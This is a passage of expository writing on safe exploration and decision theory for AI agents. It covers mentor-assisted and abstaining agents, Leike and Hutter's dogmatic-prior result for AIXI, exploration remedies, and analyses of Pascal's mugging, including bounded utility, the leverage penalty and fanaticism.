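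The guarantee fails if the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. For example, a robot might have fifty hypotheses that differ on which valves will burst under pressure but all imply that opening the drain is harmless. Because it asks for help only when its hypotheses disagree, the robot will open the drain without asking even if doing so is the trap, although the adviser would never have opened it.

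The agent can also drop the true hypothesis after a run of misleading evidence. The probability that this ever happens is at most η × N, or 1% for a hundred hypotheses and a threshold of one in 10,000. Uneventful experience doesn't lower the odds the agent gives to an unfalsifiable catastrophe, so omission from the original list is a bigger concern for such catastrophes than removal by the threshold.

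### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a finite list of possible environments is unrealistic in many applications. Their agent instead assumes that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. In each round the agent either acts or asks the mentor, and its score is its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe.

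They first prove that it is not enough for similar situations to have similar risks. For example, an agent might play a million rounds, in each of which it sees a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and chooses between two actions. The line is divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section one action, picked at random, is completely safe. The other has a small risk of catastrophe, which rises from zero at the edges of the section to 0.00005 in the middle and averages 0.000025. Nearby points have similar risks, but the agent can't learn from the mentor's choices in one section which action is safe in the next.

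If the agent asks 1,000 times, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It must guess in the rest, so it takes the risky action in about 45% of rounds. The risks add up to 450,000 × 0.000025 = 11.25, and the agent's chance of survival is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would have survived for certain. In general, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can face a chance of catastrophe that approaches 1.

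To escape this result, the three researchers limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be and tell the agent which class of policies it comes from. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, and asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is planning. As the number of rounds grows, its total chance of doing worse than the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

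In later work, Plaut and colleagues proved that the same kind of agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with traps and infinitely many states. But the agent may need to ask many questions if situations vary along many dimensions. With one dimension, their bound allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constants. With ten, it allows about 530,000, more than one every two steps.

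This approach rules out dangers that closely resemble cases known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues discuss a doctor who looks at spots on X-rays. A spot of 3.1 millimetres is usually about as risky as one of 3 millimetres. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, an agent that had asked about the smaller spot might treat the larger one as familiar and not ask. They answer that a better encoding of the X-rays would put the two spots far apart. But to build one, the designer has to know roughly where the danger begins, which the agent did not know.

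### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or may not have time for every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information about what acting would have done. Acting follows an existing policy, which gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in familiar situations and that the policy's reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from them.

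Liaw and Plaut show that an agent needs caution, but that caution can't always prevent large losses. Many bandit algorithms start by trying every option once, and in this setting the expected regret of doing so can be infinite. But suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, every situation lies 1,000 units from anything familiar, and the reward can fall by 1 per unit of distance. Acting might give 1 per round or lose 999. If acting is bad, a single attempt loses 999, and if it is good, never trying forgoes 1,000 over the run, so no algorithm can be sure of avoiding both losses.

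The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situations, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. Over a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so if the reward falls by 1 per unit of distance, a mistake inside the region loses roughly 14 at most, which is small compared with a possible total of a million. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, its average regret per round goes to zero.

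The catastrophe left out here is a cliff, where the reward drops faster than the assumed rate. Suppose situations vary along one dimension and are spread over the whole trusted region, and acting more than one unit from the familiar point actually loses 1,000. The algorithm's cells are 0.01 wide, so about 2,560 of them lie beyond the cliff. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, it learns about each cell separately, so it loses 1,000 once in each of these cells, or about 2.56 million in total, more than it could have earned in the whole run.

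The model also leaves out two other kinds of danger. In the model, doing nothing is always safe, which is not true of a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The model also has no traps, and Liaw and Plaut point out that a long enough run would make up for any given loss. Protection against permanent harm therefore requires combining abstention with a model in which the harm lasts.

### What a filter cannot tell apart

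All of these designs ignore some catastrophes, by leaving them off a list or assuming that they occur only in situations far from familiar ones. One can object that any filter for far-fetched dangers will also remove real ones that present evidence cannot distinguish from them.

Suppose a machine has opened a valve 999 times without trouble. One hypothesis predicts that the thousandth opening will trigger an explosion for no reason, and another predicts an explosion from metal fatigue. Both fit the record. A filter that drops any hypothesis of sudden disaster after a long uneventful history drops both, though metal fatigue is a real danger. A limit on the complexity of hypotheses or a cut-off on the tail of a probability distribution has the same weakness.

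The objection is correct about any filter that uses only the valve's record. But engineers have broken many metal samples in laboratories, and a filter that also used those results would keep the second hypothesis and drop the first. Whether two dangers look the same therefore depends on how much evidence the filter uses. If no evidence distinguishes two hypotheses, no filter can separate them, and neither can a careful choice of weights, because the designer would have to weight them equally.

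The usual reply is that a finite agent must leave some worlds out of its prior. Kosoy's bound illustrates the drawback of a longer list of hypotheses. The "Curiosity" theorem gives a stronger reason to filter, because its proof depends on invented heavens, in which one more pull of the lever brings endless reward. An agent that must do well in all of them keeps pulling, whatever happened on earlier pulls, while one that took every invented hell equally seriously would never touch the lever. Including every conceivable world in the prior does not settle which of these heavens and hells the agent should heed.

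The reply justifies having a filter, but not any particular one. A filter that gives a far-fetched danger a tiny weight is better than one that removes it, because a warning can then raise the weight. This advantage disappears if the danger gives no warning that could raise the weight in time.

A mentor can help an agent avoid dangers that nobody has listed. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may stay away from some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger. An agent that explores only where its mentor goes will stay away from them too, but it will also never explore a good action that the mentor never takes. Kosoy's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the adviser sometimes takes the best action, which is least plausible when nobody has ever tried that action.

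## A prior that punishes every departure from habit

An agent that gives every computable world some probability can still end up paralyzed, because its behavior also depends on how much probability each world gets. Leike and Hutter proved this for AIXI with their *dogmatic prior*, which can make the agent follow almost any fixed routine forever.

### How AIXI weighs its worlds

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. Its prior gives a computable environment whose shortest program is K bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. The weighted average of all these environments is the *universal mixture*, written ξ, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though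 another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is not computable, so researchers can only study it in theory or build approximations.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of language hardly matters. The number of mistakes it makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, and changing the language adds at most a constant to that length. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because a predictor sees the next bit even when it guesses wrong, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it took.

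### A world that pays nothing after one deviation

Take any routine π that a program can carry out, such as always pulling the left lever. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes a different action, ν gives a reward of 0 at that step and at every later one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this is the worst possible outcome. A program can imitate ν about as well as it can imitate ξ, which puts ν among AIXI's hypotheses. The dogmatic prior then gives ν most of the weight:

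$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio of 1 to ε matters. Every environment has a positive weight through ξ.

Now let the agent follow π for any number of steps, and call the resulting history h. Since ν copies ξ along this path, both gave h the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior weight on ν is

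$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

however long h is. The agent does keep learning in other ways, because ξ is itself an average over many worlds and evidence shifts the weights inside it. It may even become convinced that, if ν is false, some other action would pay far more.

The proof finishes by comparing two values. If the agent continues with π, ν and ξ agree on what it will receive, so the value is simply the value of π under ξ. If it deviates, it gets 0 with weight 1/(1+ε), and with the remaining weight it gets at most 1:

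$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore continues with π whenever it expects π to be worth more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the weight on ν is about 0.99 and the expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099. An agent whose routine gives a reward of 0.02 per step will keep to it, even if another action would give a reward of 1.

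Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the proof that works even when the mixture is not one of the agent's hypotheses. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. An environment and its twin produce the same histories with the same probabilities while the agent follows π, so the evidence can change a pair's total weight but not how that weight is divided within the pair.

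### What the agent gives up

The theorem lets Leike and Hutter construct an AIXI that fails at simple tasks. In one, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior for π makes AIXI average 1/3 as well, while random guessing would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm with an expected reward above zero. In a Markov decision process, where actions move the agent between states, it can keep the agent in any loop that gives some reward. These results also hold for other Bayesian agents if the designer can reweight their priors freely, but not for an agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes and looks further and further ahead.

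The theorem also undermines the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward under the universal mixture, and AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the test use the same prior. But the prior depends on the choice of language. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses another prior. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a suitable prior.

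AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy does better in some environment, one can construct a second environment in which the two policies behave alike up to some step, after which the other policy gets reward 0 forever and the original gets 1. An agent that always pulls the left lever is therefore Pareto optimal too.

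### When there is little left to lose

The threat of ruin may fail to deter the agent if it expects its routine to bring less than ε/(1+ε) and thinks something much better is available. If ε = 0.01, the agent gives ordinary worlds a weight of 0.0099, so it values an alternative worth 0.4 in an ordinary world at only about 0.004. It would therefore keep to a routine worth 0.005. Once the agent does deviate, any reward above 0 refutes ν.

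The agent can also escape if it is extremely short-sighted. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting bits if it cares only about the next reward, since no threat of later punishment can deter it. In the bit example, suppose that the agent has worked out the sequence and that its routine is about to get two bits wrong and the third right. With a discount factor of γ, the routine is then worth γ²/(1+γ+γ²). At γ = 0.11, where a reward one step away counts for only 11% of its face value, the routine is worth 0.0108 and the agent still follows it. At γ = 0.10 the routine is worth 0.0090, less than the 0.0099 that the agent expects from giving the correct bit, so it abandons the routine.

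Agents that know exactly where a catastrophe lies also behave differently when their prospects are poor. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) computes optimal policies for an agent whose position is a number, like a bank balance. If the number reaches zero, the agent is ruined for good. At each step it chooses between a fixed change and a gamble, and its reward is the change in its position.

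In one of Chen's growing environments, the safe action adds 1, and the gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, yet the optimal agent avoids it at the 30 positions nearest to zero, where one loss would ruin it. In a declining environment, the safe action subtracts 16, and the gamble adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50. The gamble loses 18 on average, 2 more than the safe action, but the optimal agent still takes it at the 16 positions nearest to zero. From position 10, for example, the safe action means ruin on the next step, whereas winning the gamble takes the agent to 40 and delays ruin by at least three steps. Ruin is certain eventually, but discounting makes a later ruin less bad. The agent gambled when closest to ruin in all 69 declining environments that Chen tried.

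Chen's cautious agent stops being cautious once it is 30 steps away from ruin. The dogmatic agent can't get away from the catastrophe it fears, because it expects deviating from habit to be dangerous wherever it is. But both agents are restrained by the value of what they would lose, so neither kind of fear restrains an agent that expects to lose everything anyway.

Chen's agents also knew the rules, an advantage that AIXI lacks. A simple learning algorithm without that knowledge found nearly the same values, but it had 500,000 practice runs and started afresh after each ruin. An agent with a single life can't learn about ruin by experiencing it repeatedly.

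### How strange the prior has to be

Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior unnatural. They measure how far its programming language is from an ordinary one by the length of a *compiler*, a program that translates one language into the other. A compiler from the ordinary language to the dogmatic one needs at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is only seven bits for ε = 0.01. Another bad prior in the same paper makes AIXI indifferent between all actions during a lifetime of m steps, and its bound is m bits, or 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

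The compiler in the other direction has to contain descriptions of the ordinary language, of ε and of the routine itself. A dogmatic prior for a long and arbitrary routine therefore needs a language with that routine written into it, which a designer is unlikely to choose by accident. But "do nothing" and "repeat the last action" have very short descriptions, so limiting the length of compilers would not rule out dogmatic priors for them. Such a limit also requires a reference language, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural language from the lengths of compilers between all the candidates, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

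There is a better reason to think that a neutral prior would not be dogmatic. For every hell that follows a deviation, there is a heaven that follows the same deviation and has almost the same program, with a reward of 1 instead of 0. A prior based on simplicity should give the two similar weights, so their effects largely cancel. A prior would put a weight of 0.99 on hell only if someone made it favour the hells heavily.

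A designer who wants a careful agent may choose such a prior deliberately, though, and even a much smaller weight can cause trouble. If the agent gives a weight of w to a hell that follows any deviation, deviating is worth at most 1 − w, so the agent keeps every routine worth more than that. With a weight of 0.99, it keeps even nearly worthless routines. With a weight of 0.1, it is only sure to keep routines worth more than 0.9, and it forgoes less than 0.1 per step by keeping them. But a cautious designer might well choose a weight of 0.1, and experience with the routine can't lower it. A designer is therefore more likely to end up with an agent that is slightly too attached to a good routine than with one that keeps a terrible one.

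### An agent that sits in the corner

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares approximations of AIXI and its variants in small simulated mazes, but it only cites the theorem on bad priors. The accompanying thesis, *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), demonstrates it. Aslanides put a Bayesian agent in the corner of a grid and gave it a prior under which the neighbouring squares were very probably traps. A trap would give a reward of −5 per step forever, while waiting gave −1 per step. There were no traps, and in the standard version of this maze a dispenser elsewhere gave a reward of 100 three times out of four. The agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never received a positive reward.

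On a scale where the trap is 0 and a reward from the dispenser is 1, waiting in the corner is worth about 0.04. A patient agent that was sure of reaching the dispenser once it got out would stay only if it gave the traps a weight above 0.95. The agents in these experiments typically planned only six steps ahead and didn't know where the dispenser was, so a smaller weight would probably have been enough. Aslanides built the prior by hand to produce this behaviour, so the run illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often such priors arise. The agent's behaviour resembles that of people who avoid a harmless situation and so never find out that it is harmless.

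### Exploring anyway

Leike and Hutter's own remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. They point to BayesExp, an agent that normally acts like AIXI but starts a burst of exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls towards zero over time. Trying a forbidden action would settle whether ν is true. The weight on ν never changes while the agent follows its routine, which is why AIXI's dogma is permanent. For BayesExp, this fixed weight means that the information it expects from trying the action also stays the same, so the threshold eventually drops below that amount and the agent tries it.

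Thompson sampling also works. With ε = 0.01, the agent draws an ordinary world about once in 101 draws, and the chance of drawing at least one within 100 draws is about 0.63. If the best policy for that world departs from the routine, the agent departs too, and a positive reward refutes the dogma. A cruder method is to take a random action at a small fixed rate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies this to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions, and proves that the resulting agent's performance eventually comes close to optimal. How close depends on the rate of random actions.

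Exploration can reduce reward even in worlds without traps. In the mazes of Aslanides and colleagues, Thompson sampling usually earned less reward than the ordinary Bayesian agent. It would pick a square, assume that the dispenser was there, walk to it and wait for a whole planning period, although after four steps without reward it could have been more than 99% sure that the square was empty. The thesis reports 50 runs in which Thompson sampling never found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time, because Thompson sampling plans for a single world, which takes less computation than planning for all of them.

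The greater harm comes when the feared world is real. If ν is true, Thompson sampling still draws an ordinary world just as often, because the weights are the same, so its chance of ruining itself within 100 draws is also about 0.63. BayesExp also tests the forbidden action whether or not the threat is real. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous, and the later "Curiosity" theorem shows that any agent with a guarantee of this strength faces the same problem. Leike's thesis proves that Thompson sampling's regret per step shrinks to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions. But an agent that could be sure of recovering would have had no reason to believe in ν.

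## Threats that cannot be checked: Pascal's mugging

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior needs a weight of about 0.99 on ruin to keep an agent in a nearly worthless routine, because ruin can reduce the agent's reward by at most 1 per step. If losses can be arbitrarily large, a tiny weight can have the same effect, because a larger loss makes up for a smaller probability. Anyone who can talk to the agent can then invent a catastrophe of any size, and the agent may be unable to test the claim. The standard example is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

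### Five dollars, or more deaths than anyone can imagine

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, the tower has that many levels, and the stranger's number has four arrows.

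An expected-value agent compares the money with the number of deaths it expects to prevent by paying. Let p be the amount by which paying lowers the probability of the deaths, N the number of people and c the value of the money, measured in lives. The agent pays if

$$pN>c.$$

If the agent would spend $5,000 to save a life, five dollars is worth 0.001 lives to it. If it gives the threat a probability p of 10⁻²⁰, it ignores a threat to kill ten billion people but pays once the number exceeds 10¹⁷, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that.

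Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the story into a dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. Its Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, but concedes that there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal answers that such a large repayment is much less credible.

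The mugger then claims that he can produce any finite amount of happiness by magic, and asks Pascal how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal puts the chance at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10¹⁶ days would make the exchange fair. The mugger promises 10¹⁸. Pascal expects to gain 100 days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

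Pascal commits to a probability before he hears the amount. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply to Bostrom, argues that the probability should depend on the amount. If it halves whenever the promise doubles, the expected gain stays the same and the mugger can't improve his offer by naming a bigger number. A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, objects that the mugger uses the same magic whatever he promises. If such magic exists, 10¹⁸ days may be no harder to deliver than 10¹⁶. Baumann's reply therefore works only if the probability keeps falling however large the promise gets, and a small fixed probability of unlimited magic is enough to prevent that.

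### A simplicity prior makes it worse

Even a principled prior such as AIXI's, which favours hypotheses with short programs, does not make the probability fall as fast as the number of threatened deaths can grow. If the program for the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, and replacing 3↑↑3 with 3↑↑4 takes 10 more, the change divides the weight by 1,024. But the number of deaths rises from 7.6 trillion to a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the new weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ removes only about 304 of those digits.

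This happens because the prior depends only on program length, and a short program can produce an enormous number if it runs long enough. Yudkowsky considered giving less weight to hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but objected that an agent with such a prior should also doubt that the galaxies are real, because lights on a painted backdrop would take much less computation.

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that the trouble is general. His agent gives an unknown machine a number as input and gets a number back. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the inputs and outputs it has seen so far. Each of these functions has a positive weight, and the weights can't shrink faster than some rate that a program can calculate. The utility function, which gives a value to each output,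 is unbounded, and its absolute value must be at least that of some unbounded function that a program can calculate. If k is an input that the agent has not yet tried, its expected utility is

$$\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k)).$$

De Blanc proves that this sum never converges. He lists all programs in order and defines B(x) as the largest number that any of the first x programs produces from input k. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that raises this maximum, he constructs a hypothesis that reproduces all the past data and then, on the new input, gives an output whose utility is at least as large as the new maximum. The weights of these hypotheses shrink no faster than a computable rate, so B is large enough to offset them infinitely often, and infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least 1, in absolute value, to the sum.

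The St. Petersburg game is an older puzzle with the same structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected winnings, and the total is infinite. De Blanc's theorem implies that an agent with a simplicity prior and unbounded utility faces something like a St. Petersburg game in every untried action. When the utility function is computable, the expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

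*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and values whole sequences of observations. If the agent's utility is unbounded above, in a sense that a program can exploit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below, the expected utility is always undefined. Such an agent can't compare paying the mugger with refusing, or any other two options, even if no mugger ever appears. AIXI avoids this because its rewards are bounded.

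De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. The designer can let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, choose a utility function that no program can compute, leave some computable worlds out of the prior, or bound the utility function. He considers the bound the simplest, since it guarantees that the sums converge.

### How far a stranger can steer each agent

Suppose a stranger demands 1 unit of value from an agent and threatens a loss of H. The agent gives the threat a weight of p and believes that handing over the unit would prevent the loss. The table shows three agents, one of which ignores every hypothesis with a weight below one in a million and then maximizes expected value.

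| Agent | Pays if | p = 10⁻¹², H = 1,000 | p = 10⁻¹², H = 10¹⁵ | p = 10⁻⁵, H = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | pH > 1 | refuses | pays | pays |
| Maximin | H > 1 | pays | pays | pays |
| Expected value with a cut-off at 10⁻⁶ | p ≥ 10⁻⁶ and pH > 1 | refuses | refuses | pays |

The expected-value agent will give up to pH, so the stranger has to name a large loss. If losses are unlimited, he can always name one that is large enough. The maximin agent will give up to H, whatever the weight, as long as the threat is in its ambiguity set. In the middle case, the maximin agent would give up to 10¹⁵ units and the expected-value agent up to 1,000. A designer can stop new threats from exploiting the maximin agent by closing the set to new claims, but then the agent will also ignore new warnings that are true.

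The stranger needs evidence to move the agent with a cut-off. If he does something a few million times more likely if his story is true than if it is false, the agent's weight on the story rises from 10⁻¹² to above one in a million. The agent then starts counting the threat, and the size of the loss again matters without limit. An agent that discards unlikely models and plans for the worst of the rest would be even easier to exploit once the claim cleared the cut-off, because it would pay up to H.

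### Do opposite threats cancel?

A common reply is that the mugger might just as well kill the people because the agent paid. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering somewhere, if our world is a simulation with strange rules. Nobody avoids typing it, since typing it might just as well prevent such suffering.

An averaging agent compares the probability p₁ that refusing causes the deaths with the probability p₂ that paying causes them. Paying prevents (p₁ − p₂)N deaths in expectation. Suppose p₁ is 10⁻²⁰ and p₂ is smaller by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻²⁶, so if N is 10³⁰, paying saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, N magnifies the difference between them. Because AIXI's rewards are limited, such a small difference would have a negligible effect.

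There is also some reason to expect the probabilities to differ. Another commenter argued that people keep their word more often than chance, so a threat is evidence, even if weak, that refusing is more dangerous than paying. Others replied that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, and that someone who starts with an outrageous lie for profit is unlikely to be truthful about the rest. If they are right, p₂ might be larger than p₁, and the agent should refuse just as urgently. Either way, the decision about five dollars depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate them.

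De Blanc's theorem also limits what cancellation can achieve, because a series whose terms don't shrink to zero can't converge. One can pair each huge gain with an equally huge loss so that each pair sums to zero, but a different pairing of the same terms can give a different total, and nothing in the agent's beliefs determines which pairing is correct. Cancellation works better against Pascal's original wager, in which believing in God earns an infinite reward. Yudkowsky observes that one can imagine a god who rewards only atheists, and that it is easy to argue that infinite rewards cancel because they are all the same size.

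Opposite threats don't cancel under maximin, because the agent compares only the worst result of each action. If its set of hypotheses includes one in which refusing to pay causes N deaths and one in which paying does, the worst result of refusing is N deaths, and the worst result of paying is N deaths and the loss of five dollars. The agent therefore refuses, but it would pay if a second stranger threatened N + 1 deaths unless it did. Now suppose losses are bounded and, for every action, the set contains a hypothesis in which that action leads to the largest possible loss. All actions then have the same worst result, so the agent has no reason to prefer staying on the pavement to walking into traffic.

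### Putting a limit on utility

If an expected-value agent's utility can fall by at most M, and it assigns probability p to a mugger's threat, it will never give up more than pM to avert that threat. If M is equivalent to ten billion deaths and p is 10⁻²⁰, the agent should give up at most the equivalent of 10⁻¹⁰ lives, which is far less than a cent at $5,000 per life.

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave an independent argument for a limit on utility, which *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even though losing meant death. Hardly anyone would accept such a gamble. The paper responds that a long and happy life could have infinite utility, in which case no finite prize would justify risking it.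 However, any real increase in the chance of such a life, even one in a quadrillion, would then outweigh every lesser good, and a mugger could exploit that too.

A limit on value makes choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose an agent values a history that contains N happy lives at N/(N + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. It can create one billion more happy lives for certain, or take a 10% chance of creating 20 billion. If nobody has lived before, the certain option adds 0.091 and the gamble adds 0.067 on average, so the agent takes the certain option. If 100 billion happy people have already lived, the certain option adds 0.0008 and the gamble adds 0.0014 on average, so it takes the gamble. The agent would have to study ancient history before it could decide what to do for people in the future. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has raised this kind of objection against people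 who reject gambles on tiny probabilities.

A limit on utility also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to utility functions other than a sum of rewards, and requires the function to be continuous. If a bounded but discontinuous function assigns 1 − 1/t to pressing a button at step t and 0 to never pressing it, the agent always does better by waiting one more step before pressing, but gets nothing if it waits forever.

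If utility is bounded, the mugger cannot overwhelm the agent by naming a large number. He can still benefit if the agent's prior gives his threat a large weight, as the dogmatic prior shows.

### Making great influence improbable

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, he proposed this in a comment under Yudkowsky's post in October 2007, and it became known as the *leverage penalty*. Suppose one person in some world decides the fate of N others. A person picked at random from that world has only about a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. The starting probability of any claim that someone is in this position should therefore be divided by N. If the rest of the mugger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of deaths is 10⁻¹⁰ × (1/N) × N, which is 10⁻¹⁰ for any N.

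The penalty has a rationale, which an arbitrary cut-off lacks, and it applies to the part of the story that makes the mugger dangerous. Yudkowsky objects that it prevents the agent from learning. Suppose that N is 10⁸⁰ and the stranger does something that is 10³⁰ times more likely if he is telling the truth. The odds in his favour are still at most 1 in 10⁵⁰. If N is 3↑↑↑↑3, no evidence that a human could perceive would make a difference. The agent has in effect given the claim a weight of zero, and will be reckless if the claim is true.

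The penalty is also based on the number of people affected, so it does not cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers all 10¹⁸ happy days to Pascal himself. Extending it to days of life would need a separate argument that few days can determine how so many others go.

In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger refers Pascal to research on human extinction instead of claiming magical powers. If the Earth stays habitable for about a billion years and supports an average of a billion people, around ten quadrillion people could still be born. Five dollars would then be well spent if they lowered the risk of extinction by more than one part in 10¹⁹, assuming each future life counts as much as a present one. The leverage penalty would require Pascal to divide the probability of this future by its size. But the estimate rests on ordinary facts about the Earth and its population, so the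 penalty would make him reject a conclusion that he has evidence for. He could still deny that his five dollars would reduce the risk by that much.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities, and the case for fanaticism

Most people would dismiss the mugger because his story is too improbable to consider. An agent can do the same by ignoring all probabilities below a threshold. The EA Forum's article *Pascal's mugging* objects that voting also offers a small chance of a large benefit. If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result would make each of 100 million people $100 better off, the vote is worth an expected $1,000 to them in total. An agent with a threshold of one in a million would ignore that chance and stay at home.

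What the rule ignores also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A daily risk of death of 1 in 10 million falls below the threshold every day, but over 100 years it adds up to about 1 in 275. Similarly, an agent that gives the mugger's magic a probability of 1 in 100,000 can divide this into twenty stories about where the magic comes from, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, and ignore them all.

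The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any way of dismissing tiny probabilities has a serious drawback. Imagine that someone can have one extra happy year for certain. She is offered a 99% chance of 1,000 happy years instead, which seems better. She is then offered a chance 0.99 times as large of 1,000 times as many years, and so on. After 4,600 such steps, the chance is below 10⁻²⁰. If she accepts each exchange and her preferences are transitive, meaning that she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer this last gamble to the certain year. To avoid that, she must either give up transitivity or refuse some exchange that reduces her chance by only 1%, even though the new prize can be as large as she likes. A rule that ignores chances below some threshold makes her refuse the exchange that would take her chance below it.

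*Fanaticism* is the view that, for any certain finite good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning it better than the certain good. Wilkinson defends it partly because the alternatives have consequences such as making the right choice depend on ancient history. The defence is strong because it uses principles that most people accept in ordinary decisions.

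Even so, a fanatic doesn't have to pay the mugger. Fanaticism implies that some prize would justify a gamble that really offers a 10⁻²⁰ chance of it, but it doesn't settle whether paying a stranger raises the chance of anything. De Blanc's result is a greater problem. If the fanatic's utility is unbounded and the prior gives weight to every computable world, no option has a well-defined expected value. The defence shows how to rank simple gambles with a few known outcomes, but the fanatic still needs a rule for choosing when every option has infinitely many possible outcomes.

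### Refusing as a policy

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a practical reason for refusing to pay. If tiny probabilities of vast harm can decide someone's actions, anyone can control that person by making up a big enough number, and more people will try once they hear that it works. If paying the first mugger attracts 1,000 imitators and the agent pays them $5 each, it loses another $5,000, so the policy of paying looks much worse than a single payment.

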